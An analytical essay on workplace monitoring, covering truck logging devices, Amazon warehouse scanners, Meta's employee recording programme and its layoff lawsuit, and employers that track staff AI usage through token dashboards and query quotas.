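Truck drivers can't ignore their system as easily. American rules let a freight driver drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which some called comic books because they were so easy to falsify. Since December 2017 the government has required most long-haul trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

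*Data Driven* (2022) draws on about a decade of fieldwork by the sociologist Karen Levy, who talked to truck drivers, managers, inspectors and vendors. The safety rule requires fairly little data: who is driving, when, roughly where, and how far the truck has gone. Roadside inspectors use these records to check hours, but the trucking company holds them too. Vendors also sell the log in packages that can report speed, hard braking, fuel use, idling and exact position, and carry messages between driver and dispatcher. A company that has to buy the device anyway can often add these functions cheaply.

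The business use came first, so this is not a simple case of function creep. Large fleets had tracked their trucks by satellite since the late 1980s. The safety rule then spread the hardware to small firms and self-employed drivers who had managed without it.

Companies have decent reasons to want the extra data. Fuel is one of their largest costs, customers ask when a load will arrive, and a driver who keeps braking hard may be at risk of a crash. The records can also clear a driver whom another motorist wrongly blames.

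In Levy's account, the device changed the argument between driver and dispatcher. Before, a driver could say that the road was bad or that it was time to sleep, and a dispatcher hundreds of miles away more or less had to accept it. With the device, the dispatcher could see that the driver had three legal hours left and ask why the truck wasn't moving. The legal limit on driving hours, meant to keep exhausted people off the road, could become a quota. Some companies also posted drivers' scores where their colleagues could compare them, and Levy describes bonus schemes that brought drivers' wives into the effort to save fuel.

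Some drivers protested, some left the industry, and others interfered with the equipment. Levy also found drivers who put a sticker on the truck falsely saying it had an electronic log, because inspectors found electronic records awkward to check and might wave the truck through.

The regulator tried to limit how companies used the device. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule because the agency had not addressed the risk that companies would use the logs to harass drivers. The 2015 version forbids harassment but defines it narrowly, as using the device's information to push a driver to exceed the limits on hours or to drive while ill or tired. This definition does not cover ranking drivers by fuel use.

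The safety benefit is less clear than the rise in monitoring. In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021), Scott, Balthrop and Miller found that violations of the hours rules fell after the mandate but accidents did not. Drivers at small companies also committed more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding. Levy offers a possible reason. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile and often wait at loading docks for little or no pay. This pay system had led drivers to break the hours rules, and the mandate did not change it, so drivers who could no longer work past the limit had a reason to drive faster.

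### What the scanner counts

Amazon's warehouses need scanners because the company has to know where each item is before it can sell it. Every item, shelf and container has a barcode. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that Amazon's biggest problem is a mismatch between the stock on the shelves and the stock listed in the online shop. Workers log in by scanning a barcode on their badges, so the record of where an item went also shows who moved it and how many seconds after the previous one.

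For two years from September 2020, Cheon and Erickson studied how workers experienced this system. Cheon read three online communities of warehouse workers, for at least twenty hours a week during two periods, and interviewed 16 people from those communities for an average of 81 minutes each. The interviewees worked at 16 warehouses in 12 states, and none was a manager. The researchers did not observe work inside the warehouses. Recruiting was difficult because many workers they approached cited non-disclosure agreements or suspected the researcher worked for Amazon.

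The central measure is the "rate", the number of items a worker handles in an hour. In online discussions, workers said the standard for new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, was a little over 200 an hour, and 420 at peak season. The peak figure works out to one item every eight or nine seconds. Workers who miss the rate risk discipline and eventually dismissal. One interviewee said that managers could treat even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance.

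The system also records "time off task" after a few minutes without a scan, and the worker may have to explain the gap to a manager. The record does not show whether the cause was, for example, a stopped conveyor belt or a scanner that had logged the worker out. According to one interviewee, more than two hours of time off task means instant dismissal. French regulators have since objected to some of Amazon's measures of idle time.

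Under algorithmic management, human managers still decide whether to accept a worker's explanation, and they can edit the record. One worker, whose record showed an hour of work as a break, got it corrected because of a good relationship with management, and said others might have had trouble. Another said managers recoded workers' hours to improve the throughput figures their own superiors judged them on.

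Amazon most closely monitors the work it already has to record for other reasons. It can see a picker's work because, as one worker put it, it is "something the computer has to track anyways". Restocking a station or clearing empty containers leaves no scans, so nobody gets a rate for those tasks. An engineer's requests to a coding agent also have to be recorded for other reasons.

### The tricks

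The interviewees had many "tricks," as they called them. A picker whose route had items spread far apart could log out for five minutes until the system gave the route to someone else, then log in again and hope for a better one. A worker with ten copies of a book to put away could scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten in at once, which made the time per item look very short. Workers would scan an item at a nearby friend's station so the friend could go to the bathroom without setting off the idle timer.

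In "virtual picking", a worker with a printer on the cart printed the barcodes for a shelf and its items and scanned them all while standing still. The log then showed the worker moving quickly through aisles they had not entered.

Cheon and Erickson interpret most of this using Burawoy's idea of work games. Workers who cheat the scanner to get a high rate have accepted that a high rate is the goal, so they consent to the system even as they resist it. The researchers call this active consenting resistance. The passive kind breaks a rule without exploiting the software, as when a worker sits on a case of water while no manager is looking. Cheon and Erickson call people "non-consenting" if they avoid the game altogether, for example by clocking in from elsewhere with a false GPS position.

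They also expect Amazon to tolerate many of the tricks because these keep rates high, but Amazon may be less tolerant than they expect. One interviewee said the scans let the company see when people picking from a particular aisle are 10% slower than others. If some of those scans came from a printer, the company will misjudge the aisle.

### Six kinds of control

These cases are easier to compare with the framework in *Algorithms at Work*, a 2020 review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin. It takes Richard Edwards's three tasks of control and finds two ways in which algorithms carry out each:

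- **Restricting and recommending** direct the work. Software restricts when it allows only certain actions or shows only certain information, and recommends when it steers people towards a choice.
- **Recording and rating** evaluate it. Recording collects detailed data on what people do, and rating turns the data into scores or rankings.
- **Replacing and rewarding** discipline people. Replacing means quickly dismissing workers who fall short and bringing in others, while rewarding gives those who do well more pay, better work or points in a game.

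| | Drug company's conference | The Coordinator | Truck logs and fleet software | Warehouse scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | No | Yes: a fixed menu of message types | Partly: the log enforces legal hours but does not stop the truck | Yes: the system assigns the next item and checks the barcode |
| Recommending | No | Weakly: it suggests possible replies | In some packages, such as suggested routes | Little: most prompts are instructions |
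| Recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rating | No score, though managers formed opinions | None described | Yes: driver scorecards | Yes: hourly rate and idle time |
| Replacing | No | No | Possible, but a manager decides | Yes, usually after a manager has reviewed the case |
| Rewarding | No | No | Yes: bonuses for saving fuel | Little in the interviews |

Recording is the only mechanism that all four systems share. Recording alone made people at the drug company more careful about what they wrote, but ratings appear only where a machine can count units of the work, such as miles, litres and parcels. The table also shows that control does not always develop from recording. The Coordinator restricted what people could do from the first day, and no one in the debate reports that it ever rated them.

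Coordination data from AI agents start as a record of work. Software that routes tasks between people and agents also restricts people if they can't refuse an assignment, or makes recommendations if they can. Requests, retries and reviews are as easy to count as parcels, so employers could also use them to rate workers.

Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithmic control tends to be more comprehensive, immediate, interactive and opaque than older forms of control. The warehouse fits the first two descriptions well. It was only partly opaque, because the workers knew their hourly rate and, according to Cheon and Erickson, it was the manager who was unpredictable.

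### Avoidance and more monitoring

Workers outside warehouses have also found ways around monitoring. *Workplace Surveillance* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014) mentions call-centre agents who talked to an answering machine and recorded the call as a sale. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) analyses 200 Reddit posts about workplace monitoring, written between 2019 and 2022, and interviews with ten employees and managers from several industries. Workers described stress and distrust, and many did not know what data their employer collected. They responded by complaining to each other, hiding or disguising their activity, deliberately slowing down, and quitting.

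Workers can carry out most of these responses alone, which Sum and colleagues treat as a sign of how little power the workers have. A software trick takes skill, stops working when the employer notices, and can get the worker fired. Kellogg and colleagues call resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism", including collective resistance, but Cheon and Erickson found little collective action among their interviewees. The workers shared tricks online but mostly used them alone. This may be partly because scanning leaves little time to talk and because, according to research Cheon and Erickson cite, Amazon watches for attempts to organise.

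The paper's title comes from a Reddit post about employers who compare each worker with the average. Workers who fall below it face discipline, so they speed up, sometimes compromising safety or quality. The average then rises and becomes harder for everyone to meet. Individual tricks don't solve this problem, and those that succeed make it worse for colleagues by raising the average.

In *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (2018), Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan describe a different loop among officers who screened passengers at an American airport under constant camera surveillance. The officers felt that managers watched them all the time but hardly noticed them as individuals unless something went wrong. They responded by trying to go unseen, keeping quiet and slipping away from the checkpoint when they could. Officers who kept disappearing looked to managers as if they had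 something to hide. Managers saw this as justifying more monitoring, which gave the officers more reason to disappear.

The airport managers responded to evasion by watching more closely, which complicates the earlier argument that employers have less reason to judge people by their traces once workers doctor them. A software company might likewise start logging more if engineers moved their difficult questions to a personal account and left gaps in the log.

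But not everyone who is monitored resists. Sum and colleagues cite research on London bus drivers, some of whom adjusted their driving to beat their own previous scores. Workers also use records against their employers. Rosenblat and colleagues point to lawsuits in which McDonald's workers accused the company of wage theft, which means shaving hours off time cards or making people work after they have clocked out. Such claims would be much harder to prove without a record of the hours worked.

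### How far the cases reach

Researchers who study control at work have reason to choose workplaces where it is visible. If people use a system for ten years to pass tasks around, and managers never use it for anything else, an ethnographer has very little to write about. Almost nobody studies such systems, though they may be common.

*Key Controversies About Computerization and White Collar Worklife* (Kling and Dunlop, 1992) reports the view of the sociologist Paul Attewell, who compared several theories of computer monitoring. Attewell accepted that managers have strong incentives in principle to monitor their subordinates, but thought that practical conditions weighed against it in the vast majority of workplaces. Managers have other things to control besides labour. The head of a team that invests millions will worry much more about the quality of its decisions than about a few thousand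 dollars of salary. A manager whose main cost is wages, and whose staff can't make catastrophic mistakes, has more reason to count keystrokes. Amazon's warehouses look like the second case, and most teams that supervise AI agents probably look more like the first.

Attewell was writing when monitoring took more effort. Cheap storage and ready-made dashboards have removed some of the practical obstacles, but not managers' lack of time or interest. Kling and Dunlop also fault several of the more pessimistic writers of the period for assuming that all organisations had the same strategy of control.

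The samples also lean towards conflict. Sum and colleagues found 783 relevant posts, 473 of them from a single forum called "antiwork", though they reduced its share to 70 of the 200 posts they coded. They also dropped posts with fewer comments than the median for their forum, which may have removed the duller experiences. Cheon and Erickson recruited from forums where workers often discussed struggling to make the rate, and workers who meet it easily have less reason to visit those forums.

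Interviews with workers are good evidence of how a system feels to them and which tricks exist, but weaker evidence of company policy, such as the exact number of idle minutes that leads to dismissal. No number of interview studies can show how often coordination systems are later used to judge people. To measure that, researchers would have to select systems when employers install them and follow them all for several years, including those that are never used that way.

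## Are records from AI tools already used to judge workers?

In April 2026, Meta announced that it was recording how its American employees used their computers and promised not to use the recordings to judge anyone. Twenty-six employees sued in July, alleging that the company had chosen people for dismissal partly on the basis of keystroke data and counts of AI use. Meta denies this, and nobody has yet tested the accusation against the company's records. Some other employers tell staff that managers will take their use of AI into account when judging them.

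### Meta's recording programme

Meta wanted AI agents that could operate a computer the way an office worker does, but its models still struggled with simple tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It planned to train them on examples from its own employees, collected by a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that, according to an internal memo of 21 April, the tool would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally take screenshots.

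A company with tens of thousands of people at computers all day can produce such data, which are hard to get elsewhere. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a 2024 interview with Alexandr Wang, who used to head Scale AI, a training data supplier, and now runs Meta's superintelligence team. Wang called a lack of data "the biggest blocker" for many capabilities and complained that nobody had a ready pool of valuable agent data.

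The recordings were training data, which is not quite the same as coordination metrics, but under Meta's plans one record could serve as both. In a memo the day before, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would do most of the work and employees would direct, review and improve them. He wanted the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". A log of those interventions could be used to train agents to avoid past mistakes, but it would also show how often each employee intervened.

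Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company would not use the data for performance assessments or any purpose other than training models. He also said that safeguards would protect sensitive content, but did not explain what the tool would leave out.

Platformer obtained screenshots in which an employee asked how to opt out of the recording, and Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Bosworth suggested that anyone worried about the tool recording Gmail might avoid checking personal e-mail at work. Employees in Europe were exempt because of the law there. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and some employees probably connected the layoffs with the recording.

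More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June Meta let people pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes while they handled something sensitive, but the organisers wanted the programme scrapped "entirely, immediately, forever".

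On 22 June Meta halted the programme for a different reason, after an engineer found that people across the company could open the data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The performance data may have come from appraisals that managers had open when the tool photographed their screens, so they don't prove that Meta was scoring people from the recordings. But while the files were open, the promise depended on thousands of colleagues and managers not looking at them.

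The programme was still on hold in September. Meta called this a suspension and indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It has not explained what it did with the data or whether it trained any model on them, so employees have no way to check whether Meta kept its word.

### The lawsuit over the layoffs

Meta notified the people it was laying off in May, with departures due to begin on 22 July. On 13 July, 26 of them sued under pseudonyms in a federal court in California. They claim that managers who knew the work did not draw up the list. Instead, they allege, Meta scored and ranked people with what Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes as a "constellation of internal artificial-intelligence systems". The complaint names five:

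- Metamate, the company's internal AI assistant
- "second brain" agents, which employees trained on their own messages and documents
- data from monitoring keystrokes and other activity
- dashboards that counted each employee's AI tokens
- performance rankings that software helped to produce

The dashboards also allegedly sorted employees into stages of adoption, such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled".

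The legal argument is mainly about leave. American law protects people who take time off for illness, childbirth or family care, and the plaintiffs argue that someone who is away can't build up the scores Meta was using. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that about half of the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. Eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four men had taken parental leave.

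An invented example shows how the penalty could arise unintentionally. Two engineers each use a million tokens each week they work. Over a 26-week review period, one works throughout and the other takes 12 weeks of parental leave. A dashboard that adds up tokens shows 26 million for the first and 14 million for the second, a gap of 46%, although they work in the same way. Dividing by weeks worked removes the gap. That wouldn't help someone whose disability slows them down every week, because their weekly average would also be low.

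The plaintiffs still have to show that something like this happened. All 26 had taken or requested leave, or asked for a disability accommodation, in the two years before Meta selected them, but people without that history would have been unlikely to join this lawsuit. Meta had roughly 80,000 employees. If 10,000 of them had a similar history, a process that ignored it and cut a tenth of the staff would still dismiss about 1,000 of them. The plaintiffs need the dismissal rate for people who took leave and the rate for everyone else, and Meta has the data for both.

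Meta replied that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. It backed this with a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that Doan said business leaders chose whom to lay off by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. According to Doan, nobody chose any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

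On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to stop the departures. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than being likely to win. But because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", they had no evidence to rebut Meta's sworn account. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, reports that Orrick felt bound to accept that account for the time being. According to Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, Orrick noted in the order that the parties would have to exchange evidence in arbitration to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

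An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair later. Orrick thought an arbitrator could compensate people for lost pay, health insurance and shares, but immigration status was different. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that four plaintiffs had Meta-sponsored visas and would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick gave Meta until 23 July to explain how it had chosen those four.

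Orrick still had to rule on the plaintiffs' request, made in their original complaint, for a preliminary injunction that would last until the arbitrators had decided. Meta opposed the injunction on 10 August, and MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) quotes its warning of "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations". At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick indicated that the plaintiffs would probably not get it. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the record so far had not persuaded the judge that they were likely to win, and that arbitration looked like the better place for their claims.

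News coverage has tended to combine three accusations against Meta: that it counted AI use in performance reviews, that it used recordings it had promised not to use, and that it let software choose whom to dismiss. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

### Did AI use count in Meta's reviews?

This is the best supported of the accusations, and it need not involve a broken promise. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in 2026. The plaintiffs suing Meta allege that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told employees that reviews would look at how much they used AI. Finet, in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias*, also reports their claims that an appraisal program called Checkpoint used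 AI adoption as its primary metric and that people's scores fell sharply after a holiday or a period of leave. Carrier Management (2026) reports a weaker claim, that the reviews were based only partly on AI adoption.

Meta denies that it treated AI usage as a basis for reviews. That denial is compatible with Gale's message, because impact is different from usage. If an engineer finishes a project in half the time with an agent's help, a manager can see the impact in the finished work. Leaving an agent running all night uses many tokens but doesn't by itself show impact. A company could reward impact without looking at token counts. It is hard to tell from outside whether Meta's managers kept the two apart when writing reviews.

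### Did Meta break its promise about the recordings?

Much less evidence supports this accusation. The promise covered the Model Capability Initiative, but the complaint's phrase about keystroke and activity monitoring may refer to other monitoring. Employers have long logged activity on staff computers to investigate misconduct, and Meta could have had such logs too.

The plaintiffs do draw a connection, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. They claim that Meta ran a monitoring programme across the workforce and only later announced it internally as the Model Capability Initiative. The programme they describe collects more than the one in the April memo, including browser history, e-mail and, in some cases, voice, video and location. The memo may have been incomplete, or the plaintiffs may have treated several systems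 as one, but nobody outside Meta can currently tell which.

The timing makes it somewhat less likely that Meta relied heavily on the recordings. Meta announced the programme to staff on 21 April and began the layoffs on 20 May. It had started the programme inside its AI unit earlier in the year, so it may have had longer records for some people. For most employees, though, a few weeks of mouse movements would be a weak basis for choosing among 80,000 people when the company already had years of performance ratings.

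So far, no document, witness or admission has emerged to show that anyone used the recordings to judge an employee. Logs of who opened the files and a list of the data used in the selection would do much to settle the question. The plaintiffs have asked for an independent audit of the inputs, their weights and the results. The auditor would then recalculate the scores without the effect of leave and identify any plaintiff whose selection was no longer justified.

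Proof that Meta had used the token dashboards to choose whom to dismiss would not show that it broke Stone's April promise, because that promise concerned the recordings and token counts come from a different system. Using the counts this way might still be unfair or illegal, and it would be function creep if Meta had set up the dashboards only to track spending.

### Did software choose who lost their job?

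Meta says people made the decisions, which may be true but doesn't settle the complaint. Doan's list of criteria included past performance ratings. If those ratings partly reflected how much someone used AI, a manager who dismissed the lowest-rated people would be indirectly judging them on AI use, even without looking at a dashboard. Meta also denies that AI use affected the ratings, so much of the dispute depends on how managers decided them.

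In the complaint's most damaging allegation, a manager warned one plaintiff that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to his termination. The manager then allegedly offered him a favourable performance letter if he dropped the application, and refused to put any of this in writing, to "avoid a paper trail". If true, this is strong evidence of discrimination but weak evidence that software drew up the list. The manager might have known how the scores worked, or might have held the leave against him.

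The truth may never become public, because Meta's employees had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, one person at a time. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer interviewed by Black, expects the outcomes to be confidential and to set little precedent. The plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta staff to come forward, because "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information".

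Carrier Management describes this case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. There could be few such cases because the practice is rare, or equally because people who lose their jobs this way seldom find out and confidentiality prevents those who do from telling anyone.

### Employers that count AI use openly

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, the head of the Microsoft division that makes its tools for programmers, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". She asked them to consider each person's use of AI when assessing their performance, and some teams were thinking about a formal metric. Business Insider also reported that year that Google was adding the use of AI to some software engineers' job profiles, which sets an expectation without necessarily measuring it.

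Employers have respectable reasons for judging workers on their use of AI tools. They pay for the tools whether or not anyone uses them, and a manager can reasonably mark somebody down for refusing to learn AI, just as they might for refusing to learn a new accounting system. Microsoft also had a commercial reason, because it sells AI assistants and, according to Business Insider, was worried that its own employees were slow to adopt them. An open policy at least lets workers know what counts, so they can argue about it or prepare for it. They can also inflate their usage figures, as some Amazon employees reportedly did when teams there tracked AI use.

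Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, is harder to classify. In June 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that Salesforce had an internal dashboard showing which AI tools each team used and how much. The company also asks employees to take AI courses and earn a certification called Agentblazer Status. According to *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI* (Semjonova, 2026), the company says that the status is not tied to performance reviews, that the dashboards help it understand adoption and find obstacles, and that it "does not have companywide AI usage leaderboards".

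Salesforce's promise about reviews covers only the certification, which records the courses a person has finished. The company gave a purpose for the dashboards but did not rule out other uses. One anonymous source told Semjonova that senior people tracked employees' token consumption on a leaderboard, linked it to individual performance profiles and noted who fell behind. Another employee believed that AI use already affected performance ratings or soon would. Semjonova infers from the company's wording that probably only parts of Salesforce track AI use this way. The wording allows for that, but a company with no leaderboards could have given the same answer.

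A source told Semjonova that some Salesforce employees were afraid to admit that they needed help with AI or didn't know where to begin while the company was watching their progress. Salesforce offers them training and says 91% of its employees feel confident using AI in their daily work. But if staff suspect that the dashboard feeds into appraisals, the people who most need the training have a reason to hide that they need it, even if the suspicion is wrong.

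| Employer and record | What the employer has said about its use | Evidence that it affected individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: recordings of keystrokes, clicks and screens | Only for training models, never for performance assessment | The plaintiffs' allegation |
| Meta: dashboards of token use | Not a basis for reviews or layoffs (said after the lawsuit) | The plaintiffs' allegation |
| Salesforce: AI certification | Not tied to performance reviews | None reported |
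| Salesforce: dashboards of AI use | For understanding adoption and finding obstacles | Anonymous employees' accounts |
| Microsoft's developer division: managers' view of each person's AI use | Part of the performance assessment | An executive's instruction to managers, as reported by Business Insider |

Only Meta's recordings and Salesforce's certification had a stated limit on their use before anyone publicly accused the company of misusing them. Microsoft had stated no such limit. The clearest evidence that AI use counts in appraisals comes from the employer that announced it, because quietly checking a dashboard usually leaves no document, unlike an executive's instruction.

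### How common is algorithmic management?

These are a few large technology companies, most of which sell AI themselves. The best international figures on employers in general come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a survey published in 2025 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covered mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the firms used at least one tool that instructed, monitored or evaluated workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

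Those numbers are high partly because the definition is wide. It includes programs that schedule weekly shifts or record when people arrive, even if those programs contain no AI. A firm also counts as a user if it uses a tool on only one team. If 100 firms each used such software on a tenth of their staff, a survey of firms would show 100% using it, while a survey of workers would show 10% affected.

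The OECD asked managers about the tools, but not the people they manage. The managers mostly liked the tools, which they thought often improved their decisions and made their jobs more satisfying. But some could not easily follow a tool's logic, and some were unsure who was accountable when it got something wrong.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers across the European Union and published the results in 2025. More than a third said that their employer monitored their working hours digitally, and around a quarter said that software allocated their working time automatically. These shares are well below the OECD's 79%, as expected when a survey asks whether a tool affects a particular worker. Workers can only report the monitoring they know about, so the true shares may be higher.

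Both surveys measured the broad practice of managing people with software. Neither counted how many employers use AI agent traces, or token and retry totals, in performance reviews. A firm that schedules shifts by computer would count the same in the OECD's headline figure as one that ranks its engineers by their retries.

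## Do these metrics show who works well?

Suppose an employer ranks two engineers by how many requests they send an AI agent per task, assuming that better engineers need fewer. Each engineer finishes 100 tasks, but Engineer A gets mostly easy ones and Engineer B mostly hard ones.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90, at 2 requests each | 20, at 1.5 requests each |
| Hard tasks | 10, at 10 requests each | 80, at 8 requests each |
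| Total requests | 280 | 670 |
| Average per task | 2.8 | 6.7 |

B needs fewer requests than A on both kinds of task, yet B's overall average is more than twice as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A manager who gives the hardest work to the strongest engineers will produce this reversal without meaning to.

The usual correction is to apply both engineers' rates to the same mix of tasks. Together they finished 110 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. On that mix, A would average 5.6 requests per task and B 4.4, which puts them in the right order. But this correction requires knowing which tasks were hard. The record that Hou and colleagues propose includes the type of task, but two tasks of the same type, such as bug fixes, can differ enormously in difficulty. An employer can't safely infer difficulty from the number of requests either, because every easy task that A struggled with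 would then count as hard. A's average for hard tasks is also based on only ten tasks. If one of them had taken 50 requests instead of 10, the average would have been 14.

The correction also doesn't change the assumption about requests. An engineer who asks the agent to test its own patch sends more requests and may let fewer bugs through.

Other measures have the same weakness, and they often disagree with each other. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. 86% of respondents were satisfied with it, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between a developer's two answers was 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 reported saving more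 than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The time savings are developers' own estimates, and neither question covers code quality. In interviews, 11 developers and managers raised other considerations, such as how easily a colleague can review the work and how the tool affects their own expertise.

### A quota of 200 queries

Once a number affects pay, some people will try to improve the number instead of doing the work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure how much this happened at one company because they had the text of every query employees sent to its AI assistant.

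The company makes medical devices in China. In March 2025 it opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, who could use it to search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. After a month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the quota got a warning, and those who kept missing it paid a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

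By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once, but many were clearly sending queries to meet the quota. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month and 7–8% in the last few days. Gong and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries by content, and found that 31% either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries word for word or had nothing to do with work. The real share of pointless queries may be higher, because the model would classify a pointless question about the company's own products as work.

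Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters cut the quota to 100. Headquarters announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches treated 100 as the new rule while others waited for confirmation. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the analysis switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year.

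Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues had a comparison group. They compared the change in branches that had switched to the lower quota with the change over the same months in branches still on 200. They did this to separate the effect of the quota from that of everything else that changed, such as the season or employees' familiarity with AI. If queries fell by 40 per person in the first group and by 11 in the second, for example, they would attribute the difference of 29 to the lower quota. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, as they had before the switch.

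The actual estimate was also about 29 fewer queries per employee each month, a fall of 30%. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Other work queries fell by fewer than three, which may be chance, although the margin of error also allows for a fall of about a dozen. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual output the researchers could see.

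The salespeople were selling more while the company's figures showed employees using AI much less. Most of the lost usage was padding, but a manager reading those figures would have seen a setback.

The sales figure is less certain than the query figures. It comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 14%. The time saved seems too small to explain it, since 29 queries a month would take less than two and a half hours even at five minutes each. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush may also have crowded out selling, but they cannot separate the possible causes.

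The study doesn't show that the original quota was a mistake, either. The company introduced it everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, and many of the people who tried the assistant that spring might never have done so without the quota. Fortune (2026) quotes an argument for such pressure, that without an incentive to try something new, "most of us won't". The company also kept a quota after lowering it. A quarter of active users then exceeded the target by more than 10%, compared with 5% before, so the metric had begun to reflect how useful some people found the assistant.

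### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon employees could have AI agents do the padding that employees at the medical-device company had to do themselves. In May 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* described MeshClaw, a new in-house tool for creating AI agents that act for employees in workplace software. Some employees said colleagues were giving these agents unnecessary jobs to raise their token counts, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and earlier in the year it had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards.

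Amazon told employees that it would not use the token statistics in performance evaluations, and a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the company discouraged managers from using them to measure performance. Several employees still believed that managers were watching, and one said, "Managers are looking at it." Amazon had recently stopped showing the statistics to whole teams, but managers could still see them. Employees who doubted Amazon's promise had a reason to inflate their numbers, whether or not the company kept it.

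On 29 May Amazon shut down KiroRank, a leaderboard for use of its AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon told Lichtenberg, for *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026), that the leaderboard was still in beta and that only some employees had used it. Employees had built it, and the company said it was never a formal or approved tool. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that the dashboard and its badges had achieved their goal of creating awareness of AI. Some employees suspected the real reason was cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, came close to confirming this when he told employees, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but that inflated usage had cost Amazon money. The Miami Herald quotes his advice: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

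One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough. According to Tech Newsday, management said this in a performance review. The employee called automating the prompts "the most fun I've had at work", and Burawoy found something similar among the machine operators and their bonus game. Amazon denies that it tracks usage as a performance metric and says that it monitors tokens to understand cost and efficiency. One anonymous account can't establish whether that is true, since a manager could have decided that the employee used AI too little without looking at the leaderboard.

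Amazon returned to the subject on 27 October in a memo to its software engineers and their managers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes Amazon's admission that everyone knows "how deeply flawed these metrics are". The metrics include token use, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and reviews. Even so, Amazon's engineering leaders wrote that the usage figures had correlated well with the results that matter. They considered it appropriate for engineers to use the metrics carefully when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. The memo does not mention whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions. It is vaguer than the promise employees had heard in the spring, but does not clearly withdraw that promise.

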